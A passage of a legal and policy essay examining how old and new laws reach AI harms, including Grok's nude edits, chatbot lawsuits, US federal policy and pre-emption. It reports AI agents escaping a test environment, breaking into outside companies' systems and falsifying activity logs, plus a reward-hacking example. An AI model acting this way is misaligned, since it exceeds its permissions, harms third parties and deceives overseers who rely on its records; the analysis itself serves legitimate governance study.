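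- **Deployers**, the organisations and professionals that use AI systems. They break it only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

The second test for providers is the one that matters for Grok, because xAI could say it never meant Grok to be a nudification tool. The regulation's preamble gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*).

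The ban's main addition to the older laws is that a provider can break it before anyone has published an image. It also applies to small websites and to a chatbot's private conversations, which the DSA largely does not cover. But it covers fewer images than privacy law does. The preamble excludes realistic pictures of partly naked adults whose intimate parts are covered, so the ban generally allows edits that put an adult in a bikini. For children, the regulation uses a 2011 definition that requires sexually explicit conduct or a sexual depiction of the child's genitals. Some of the images CCDH counted may not meet that definition, although Vergnolle describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material.

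Here is how the laws would apply to four cases involving an adult in Denmark who has not consented, if the Danish bill were in force as drafted:

| Case | GDPR | DSA | Copyright notice | Danish bill | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok posts a fake nude made from her selfie | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if safeguards were inadequate |
| Grok posts a bikini edit of a photo her friend took | Yes | Possibly | Only the friend can send one | Yes | No |
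| A nudification site makes a fake nude that its user keeps | Yes, against the site | Mostly no | Little use | No | Yes, against the site |
| A teenager makes one at home with a downloaded model and keeps it | Probably not | No | Little use | No | Not against the teenager, possibly against the supplier |

The ban does not cover the teenager because the AI Act does not count private, non-professional users as deployers. It leaves them to criminal law, which differs between member states.

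Enforcement against Grok may also be harder because X previously left Grok out of its DSA risk assessments. The preamble makes those assessments the starting point for AI built into a very large platform, though it preserves the power of the Commission's AI Office to investigate for itself.

Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing EU rules. Early evidence on the ban gives her some support. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, and the Commission is consulting on its guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). But a site with no office or assets in Europe can ignore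 a fine under the AI Act as easily as one under the GDPR, so authorities may have to act against the payment companies, app stores and internet providers it depends on.

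## Which AI risks does none of these laws reach?

Older laws applied to Grok's images partly because the victims were identifiable and the evidence was public. Many other AI risks have no identifiable victim until the harm occurs. The table shows how the five laws apply to five risks from an ordinary commercial chatbot whose developer trained it on web text and sells access online. "Yes" means the risk itself can trigger the law. "Indirectly" means the law applies only because of something else about the chatbot, usually its training data. "Before" and "after" mean before and after the harm occurs.

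| Risk | Privacy | Copyright | Product liability | Antitrust | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice to a user | Indirectly, before | Indirectly, before | Yes, after | No | No |
| Help with a cyberattack | Indirectly, before | Indirectly, before | Sometimes, after | No | If the user is foreign (disputed), before |
| Help with a biological weapon | Indirectly, before | Indirectly, before | Sometimes, after | No | If the user is foreign (disputed), before |
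| A model acting against its developer's instructions | Indirectly, before; yes, after, if it takes personal data | Indirectly, before | If it injures someone, after | No | Only if the model or controlled technology leaves the country, before |
| Power gathered in few hands | Indirectly, before | No (licence costs may add to it) | No | Sometimes, before or after | No |
| *What a court or regulator can order* | *An end to the processing, deletion, fines* | *Damages, an injunction, destruction of copies* | *Compensation, sometimes punitive damages* | *An end to an agreement, a blocked merger, a break-up, triple damages* | *A licence requirement, a ban, penalties* |

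Privacy and copyright law are weaker than they look in the table, because a regulator or judge could use them against a dangerous model only by objecting to its data.

Product liability covers few cyberattacks because most cause only financial loss, for which American courts generally don't award product liability damages. If an attack disabled a hospital and a patient died, her family could sue the developer, but they would have to overcome the argument that the criminal who chose to attack was responsible. After a biological attack, the victims would also have to show which model had helped, which may be impossible if the attacker ran published weights on his own computer. Even if they won, the damage could be many times what the developer is worth.

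Export controls can apply before such an attack, but normally only when the recipient is foreign. The dispute over Fable 5 did not settle whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. A US company that knowingly supports a biological weapons programme needs a licence wherever the programme is, but a company with millions of customers seldom knows what one of them is building.

Antitrust law only sometimes reaches concentrated power because it doesn't ban power as such. In *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966), the Supreme Court distinguished a monopoly that a company builds by improper means from one it gains through a superior product. A developer that built a far better model than its rivals', without buying or excluding them, would break no antitrust rule. The law also deals with power in markets, so it does little if a company gains influence over an army or an election.

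### A dangerous model that nobody sells

Suppose an American company trains a highly capable model only on text it has licensed and cleared of personal data. It keeps the model on servers in the United States, lets only American staff use it and never sells access. The model could help someone design a pathogen or attack a power grid, and the company has barely tested it.

| Law | Why it does not apply | A small change that would bring it in |
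|---|---|---|
| Privacy (GDPR) | The training text contains no personal data, and the company has no users in Europe | The company offers accounts to people in Europe |
| Copyright | The owners agreed to the copying | An engineer adds a pirated book |
| Product liability | The company has sold nothing, and nobody is hurt | The company sells access, and a defect injures someone |
| Antitrust | The company acts alone | It agrees with a rival to delay a model, or buys the rival |
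| Export controls | Nothing leaves the country, and no foreign national has access | An engineer on a work visa handles the weights, and BIS requires a licence |

BIS repealed its control on model weights in November 2026, so in the export example it would now have to send the company a letter, as it did to Anthropic, or show that a forbidden user or use was involved. Even then, the licence requirement would not stop American staff from using the model.

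Most of these changes have little to do with danger, and the delay agreed with a rival might make everyone safer.

The company could be a good deal less careful about its data, as real developers may be, and still avoid these laws. Under Judge Alsup's reasoning in *Bartz*, it could buy and scan books without a licence. The GDPR also generally does not cover an American company that has no European office, offers nothing to people in Europe and does not monitor them, so some personal data in the training text would make little difference.

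If the model did injure someone, the victim could sue the company for negligence, which requires neither a sale nor a product.

### Which laws applied to OpenAI's escaped agents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into outside companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the model mainly responsible was internal, as in the example above, and OpenAI described it as "not intended for public release".

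None of the five laws suited the case. OpenAI had not sold the internal model, nobody had reported a physical injury, and the break-in involved no agreement between competitors. If the agents exposed Europeans' personal data, the GDPR would normally require the company that controlled the data, which was the victim of the attack, to report the breach to a regulator.

Lawyers turned first to laws against hacking. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked whether the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act could expose a company to liability when the intruder was an autonomous agent. They also noted Anthropic's disclosure that its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. The Act is hard to apply because it requires intent, and no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, as Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out. LawAI thinks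 there is a respectable argument for applying the Act anyway and wants prosecutors to test that argument. It also wants Congress to extend the Act to developers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through AI agents.

California's computer crime law fits better, because it also covers someone who knowingly "causes" unauthorised access. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the incident on 29 September. The group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), relies on a section of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, that stops a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

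LASST's case therefore combines an old ban on hacking with a new rule written for AI. The new rule removes an excuse, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Its best evidence may be the timing. LASST alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, before the attack on Hugging Face. Continuing after a warning looks worse than being taken by surprise, but a court could still find that OpenAI was careless and did not act knowingly. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

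LASST must also show that it lost something itself, since it is not the company the agents attacked. It says it lost dozens of hours of staff time to briefing officials and the public. This argument has a chance, since California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer in 2023 partly because the association's staff had diverted 200 to 250 hours to the dispute. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", had not.

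Public officials have wider powers. Alabama issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports on a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI under unfair competition and nuisance law, asking a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

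Florida has asked for the most preventive order. Bot Mutiny reports that on 28 September its attorney general asked the court hearing the state's June lawsuit for a temporary injunction against developing models without independent oversight. Such an order would apply even to unsold models, though it would stretch the remedy much as the other states' demand to restrict self-improving models does.

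### Who had to be told?

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI said five days later that the attack came from its own agents. American AI laws probably did not require OpenAI to say anything. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, makes developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. An official from that office told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

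Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the third category requires a catastrophe on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

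The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Investigators later found that some had falsified their activity logs, which strengthens the case that deception occurred. The catastrophic risk requirement remains the hardest to meet, and a developer has to judge whether an incident meets it before officials have any information of their own. Arnold and Llerena point out that incident reports are supposed to provide that information.

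California would have learned little from a report in any case. LawAI says it only has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether internal use was involved and a "short and plain" description. It is also unclear whether the internal model was large enough to count as a frontier model under the law.

OpenAI did tell the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. LawAI doubts that the wording of the Act clearly required this. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI signed, both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document binds a court.

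It was also unclear whether the Act covered the internal model, because it mainly covers models on the EU market. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part. LawAI thinks their involvement gave the AI Office a stronger claim to a report on the whole incident. An attack by internal models alone might go unreported. OpenAI did not report an attack by its agents in May on the software registry RubyGems. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

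Much of what the public knows about the incident comes from outside investigators OpenAI chose to admit. Mission Local reports that the investigators could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says its effort to understand the incident has been extensive and transparent.

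### What the new laws require

Critics often say that none of the purpose-built laws requires a developer's safety measures to be adequate, which is roughly right for California but too strong for the European Union.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties bind developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for such plans. A company could therefore comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. SB 53 also does not require outside audits, unlike a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024.

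*SB 53* covers part of the gap that the unsold model exposed. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This would give officials some warning before anyone was hurt. However, as LawAI observes, a company can limit what officials learn by assessing those risks less thoroughly, and the state's emergency office cannot order a technical investigation.

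Arnold and Llerena classify the New York, Illinois and California laws as transparency laws. New York's legislature first passed a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but dropped it from the final version. The ban would have required officials to judge whether a model was safe enough.

The EU AI Act goes further. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risks. The developer must test the model, "assess and mitigate" those risks, report serious incidents and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

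The EU explicitly requires adequate security and lets an official judge whether a developer has done enough about other risks. The AI Act does not say how much risk is too much. Under the Code of Practice, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them to the AI Office. That leaves companies a good deal of discretion, but much less than a law that only requires them to publish a plan.

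EU law may not cover a model that its developer never meant to sell. LawAI reports an argument that a developer must comply from the start of development, with enforcement waiting until launch, but this applies only if the developer intends to sell the model in Europe. California's law covers internal use, but it mainly requires developers to provide information and gives regulators weaker powers than EU law does.

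Neither law deals with the concentration of power. The Code of Practice requires developers to address the risks of cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is similar. A company that lawfully used its own model to gain enormous economic or political power would have to publish its safety framework like any other.

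### Does negligence law already require adequate safety?

Some lawyers would say that negligence law already imposes the duty the critics are looking for. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code, which dates from 1872, makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of ordinary care. It applies to internal models and to companies of any size, and it has no computing threshold. Mondaq suggests that negligence suits the Hugging Face incident better than hacking law because OpenAI deliberately tested models with offensive abilities while their safety classifiers were switched off.

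Negligence law also lets a court reject the standards of a whole industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because an entire trade may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A jury could find every AI company's containment inadequate. By contrast, a law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks lets them set the standard.

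This is a good reason to think American developers have a duty to be careful, but the duty does less to address the problem of the unsold model, because people normally can't sue for negligence until they have suffered a loss. It also doesn't give officials the right to inspect the model or read the company's test results. Lawyers and insurers may press a company to take care in advance, but they too depend on what the company tells them.

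The law also doesn't compensate every kind of loss. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, California's Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover lost income from the gas company in negligence, because they had suffered no injury or property damage. If AI agents shut a company down for a week, its claim for lost income might face the same objection. Hugging Face could argue that damage to its systems is property damage, but it would have to sue.

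The new laws and negligence law could work better together than either does alone. A developer that ignored its published framework would give an injured claimant strong evidence of carelessness. A developer that followed a weak framework could cite its compliance as a defence, but courts usually treat compliance with a statute as relevant but not decisive, so a jury could still decide that the framework should have required more.

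## Does stretching old law help or distort the safety law that follows?

When officials stretch an old law to cover AI, they may change what legislators do next. Legislators might decide they can leave the subject alone, or they might see what existing law lacks. People who argue for either effect often rely on little more than the order of events.

### Four ways an old law could distort a new one

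Legislators may decide that existing law already covers the problem. The Cato Institute's case for generally applicable law could lead them to that conclusion about fraud and discrimination. Some evidence of this comes from the EU, where several governments opposed the AI Liability Directive because they thought other laws were enough. They stated this reason themselves, which is better evidence of cause than timing would be. But the laws they had in mind were new or recently updated, so the example doesn't involve stretching old law.

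The first agency to act on a risk under old law may also be given responsibility for it under the new law. Nine years after the Supreme Court rejected the Food and Drug Administration's claim that it could regulate tobacco, Congress gave the agency that power by statute. This was sensible because the agency had studied cigarettes for years. It would be less sensible to leave AI safety with an export licensing office just because it had acted first by sending a letter on the subject.

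A new law may reuse the old law's categories. President Biden's 2023 reporting order, the later export control on model weights and California's SB 53 all set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The shared number suggests that later drafters copied earlier ones, although they may all have taken the same technical advice.

Finally, companies may spend money on compliance that doesn't make anyone safer. OpenAI's publicity campaign in Italy and Anthropic's purchase of printed books served the aims of the laws involved, but neither changed what a model could help someone do. We don't know whether the companies would otherwise have spent the money on safety.

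### Governance misspecification

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a LawAI article, describes a fault that can affect both old and new laws. Lawmakers often cannot write their real aim into a rule, so they use a proxy that is easier to define or measure. Governance misspecification occurs when the proxy fails to serve the aim.

The term comes from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming it would finish the course to get them. The program scored more by driving in circles and collecting the same bonuses over and over.

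A poorly specified rule can cover too much or too little. For example, if a park bans vehicles to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the ban covers electric cars, which emit none, but not diesel generators.

A proxy can also work at first and become less useful over time. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second, as a proxy for machines that could help design missiles and nuclear weapons. Ordinary computers soon passed that speed, and officials raised the limit repeatedly. By the end of 2000 it was 85 billion, about 436 times the original figure. By then buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the limit had little effect, but it remained in force until 2006.

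Thresholds based on training computation could become outdated in the same way. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026, an eighth as many. It would fall well below California's threshold while being as capable as the models the threshold was meant to cover.

A stretched law has this problem from the start, because its proxy was chosen for a different aim. Citizenship, for example, is a reasonable proxy for whether a missile blueprint might reach a foreign army, but a poor one for whether a customer will misuse Fable 5.

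LawAI recommends that lawmakers state a rule's purpose in its text, review the rule regularly and update it quickly. Quick updates are possible under an old law, as BIS showed when it revised its chip rules in 2023. A statement of purpose is less helpful when a law is stretched, because it directs judges to the law's original aim.

### The case that stretching helps

The opposite view is that legislators learn from the use of old law. A failed case shows what the law doesn't cover, a lawsuit uncovers documents, and an unpopular order makes it awkward for a legislature to do nothing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, suggests that reviewing existing powers can help identify where officials need new ones.

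Bommasani and colleagues also describe a case that should temper this hope. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of the computers on the internet within a day. Prosecutors convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The case exposed the internet's weak security very publicly, but the weaknesses remained and became harder to fix as the network grew. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that when specific rules are missing, oversight falls largely to the courts, which react to one case at a time. They do not show that the prosecution caused the neglect, and policymakers might have ignored the problem anyway.

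Both views predict that an old law will come first and a new one later, so that sequence alone can't show which is right. Better evidence includes legislators' stated reasons, wording that one law copies from another, and dates that rule out an explanation.

### The EU AI Act and product safety law

The EU AI Act is a test case for whether a new law inherits old categories. Legislators wrote a new statute instead of stretching an old one, but they modelled much of it on EU product safety law. Under that law, the maker of a toy or a lift decides what the product is for, checks it against safety requirements and attaches a CE mark before selling it. The AI Act applies a similar procedure to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

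The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. National governments had begun to discuss general-purpose systems before ChatGPT, but the chapter on models came afterwards, and negotiators agreed on it only in December 2023.

The product safety model fits these systems badly, partly because it relies on a product's purpose. As Wang and Barocas (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, the same general model can write children's stories, draft contracts or screen tenants, each with different risks. Regulators who want one rule for all these uses have to base it on technical features such as the amount of computation. Wang and Barocas describe the resulting rules as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

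General models are also harder to test before sale. The developer of a hiring program can hold back some past cases with known outcomes and count how many the program gets right. A general model has no single task to score, so testers measure broad abilities, which may be a poor guide to how it performs in a particular job. Customers can change its behaviour with prompts or further training.

The moment of sale is also a poor place for safety rules to start. Product law mainly controls goods once someone puts them on the market. The AI Act takes that concept directly from product law, which is strong evidence that it inherited the problem. As a result, it was unclear whether the Act covered the internal model behind the attack on Hugging Face.

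Wang and Barocas would rather regulate uses and their effects than models. That works well for hiring software, but it would give officials little basis for acting when a model escapes its test environment before anyone has put it to use.

Borrowing from product-safety law also had benefits. The Commission's power to make a company withdraw or recall a general-purpose model resembles the power authorities have over dangerous appliances, and California's frontier law contains nothing like it. Legislators could also add to the borrowed framework, as they did with rules for general-purpose models and later with the ban on nudification tools.

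### From the chatbot lawsuits to California's companion law

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, followed a lawsuit brought under existing law. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over her son's death, and three months later, in January 2025, state senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, but not, for example, bots used only for customer service.

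The table compares the main allegations in *Garcia* and *Raine* with what the law requires.

| What the families alleged | What SB 243 requires |
|---|---|
| Character.AI did not check users' ages | No age checks; the extra duties apply when the company knows a user is a minor |
| A character had sexual conversations with a 14-year-old | Reasonable measures to avoid showing known minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct |
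| ChatGPT gave a 16-year-old information about suicide methods | A published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services |
| OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages, but the system never ended a conversation or alerted anyone | No duty to end a conversation or alert a parent |
| The chatbots encouraged emotional dependence | For known minors, a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human |

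SB 243 addresses most of the dangers in the lawsuits but requires less than the families thought necessary. The only specific safeguard it names for conversations about suicide is referring users to help. OpenAI says ChatGPT did this repeatedly for Adam Raine, who still died.

From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number could easily become a poor measure of safety, because a rise might mean that the software had become better at noticing distress or that more users were in distress.

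Garcia campaigned for the bill, which is some evidence that her lawsuit helped produce the law. But she could have campaigned as a bereaved mother without suing, so it is hard to separate the effect of the lawsuit from that of the death. *Raine* cannot have prompted the bill, since the parents sued seven months after Padilla introduced it. But the case was in the news a few weeks before Newsom signed the bill, and may have helped persuade him.

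California's legislators do not seem to have thought the lawsuits were enough. SB 243 leaves other legal claims intact and adds a new one, under which an injured person can claim at least $1,000 per violation. Liability law also did not weaken the new duties. The legislature passed a stricter bill as well, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. Newsom vetoed it because he thought it might amount to a total ban on children using such products.

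### Federal policy on frontier models in 2026

The US government took six main steps on frontier models between June and December 2026.

| Date | Step | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on testing models for hacking ability before release | No |
| 12 June | Export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, until 30 June |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | No |
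| 4 August | Framework for government review of frontier models | No |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | No |
| 3 December | Deadlines for carrying out the accord | No |

The only binding step used a stretched law.

President Trump had doubts about even the voluntary testing. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that Trump signed the June order less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony because of concerns about a similar policy. The order put the National Security Agency in charge of the testing programme.

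A binding order against one company can put pressure on another to comply with a voluntary request. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at officials' request two weeks after the export order against Anthropic, then released a version to the public on 9 July. It may have agreed with the officials' concerns, but it also had good reason to wonder what would happen if it refused. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls the two episodes together a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

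The August framework was less open. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading companies agreed to it at the White House and that smaller AI labs were unhappy about the secrecy. Secrecy also weakens the argument that legislators learn from improvised measures, because outsiders cannot see which rules work.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the September accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they accepted in December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.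 According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The Hugging Face attack closely fits that description, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### Did improvised power replace a statute or prepare one?

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) makes the best case that Congress should replace improvised uses of old law with a statute. Bullock, who was first author on the 2024 survey of federal powers, argues that even if the export order was justified, officials had to scramble for powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process.

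However, the statute he discusses was not a response to the order. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in early June, more than a week before Lutnick's letter. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had motivated her.

The draft would make large developers publish safety plans, report incidents and hire licensed auditors. The clearest documented influence on it was another new law, California's SB 53. Bullock notes that some of the draft's transparency provisions come almost word for word from that law.

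In September, senators from both parties were working on a separate bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) relays a report that their main motive was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, and describes wider concern about developers losing control of their models. Again, the export order was not the reported cause.

Stretching old law may have influenced one provision. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models, while the June draft relied mainly on disclosure, audits and penalties. Between the draft and this proposal, the Commerce Department had shown that Washington could block a model, and OpenAI's agents had shown why it might want to. Either event, or both, could explain why the negotiators wanted the power.

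The argument that improvised power replaced a statute also rests mostly on the order of events. On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation, and two weeks later he signed a voluntary accord. He may have wanted to take pressure off Congress. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the commitments binding, in which case the accord would be a first draft of binding rules. Trump opposed regulation before the accord, and that alone is enough to explain why no bill had become law.

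The accord's audits could still distort a later statute, because each company hires its own auditor. Bullock warns that under a similar arrangement in Illinois, auditors would compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The June draft would have CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, license auditors and write conflict-of-interest rules to prevent this. The accord would distort the statute if Congress copied its looser arrangement because companies were already used to it. But Congress might also learn from a year of voluntary audits what auditors need to see.

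Security officials might also remain in charge of AI oversight. The National Security Agency runs the testing programme, and the Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that agreed the accord's deadlines. They know a lot about hacking, but they are less obvious choices for overseeing a chatbot's effects on teenagers, and they work largely in secret. The June draft would give the main role to CAISI instead.

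### What would pre-emption leave to the states?

Congress has debated since 2025 whether federal law should displace state laws on AI. Supporters of pre-emption want companies to follow one national standard. Opponents fear that Congress will cancel the state laws and put little in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Senator Ted Cruz proposed another that September. According to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the White House's framework would pre-empt state AI laws without creating new regulators.

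Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would create federal safety rules and, in exchange, block state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the draft would not block product liability and other common law claims, general laws on copyright, privacy and civil rights, or state rules on AI systems that companies have already deployed.

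Trahan's office and Bullock differ on which state laws the draft would block. The office lists the three state frontier laws, whose main duties would become federal, along with a Californian law on training data and part of another on watermarks. Bullock expects courts to also consider what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did when it stopped California from regulating slaughterhouses through a ban on selling certain meat. Under that test, the draft would also displace parts of a Texas law against developing AI to make child abuse images, and perhaps some states' rules on chatbots for children, if companies could comply only by retraining a model. He thinks the draft would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it would block stronger laws that states might pass by 2029.

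By sparing general laws, the June draft would push states towards stretching them. Suppose California wanted developers to contain their AI agents better during tests. Under the draft, its legislature probably could not pass a law requiring this, but its attorney general could still ask a judge to order it under public nuisance law, as he has done in the case against OpenAI. The state would be left relying on a single lawsuit and a judge's reading of an old doctrine, without the hearings, technical advice and rule for every company that legislation allows.

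The Cato Institute sees less of a problem, since states could still update their general laws. It suggests that Congress clarify that amending a general law to mention AI does not make it an AI law. That would help with fraud or discrimination, which general laws already prohibit, but not with testing or containment, because states have no general laws on those to update.

ARI would allow pre-emption only in return for a strong federal system, and only for the specific functions that Congress takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risks. It would also stop companies from using compliance with the federal rules as a shield against lawsuits. Obernolte and Trahan have moved somewhat in this direction. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, a supporter says the pair's revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, has narrower pre-emption than the June draft.

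None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks a federal standard is possible but expects the patchwork of state laws to continue. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) notes that the president could still veto any bill.

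Tobacco is a precedent for leaving states with only general law. Bommasani and colleagues note that weaker federal rules pre-empted the states' stronger efforts to deal with smoking. From 1969, federal law barred states from setting their own health-based rules on cigarette advertising. In the 1990s the states sued the tobacco companies under general laws, including consumer protection law. Pre-emption was not their only reason for suing, since they largely wanted to recover the cost of treating smokers. In 1998 most of them settled for about $206 billion over 25 years and new limits on advertising. The old laws eventually worked, but it took the states almost 30 years to win advertising limits that they might otherwise have been able to legislate.
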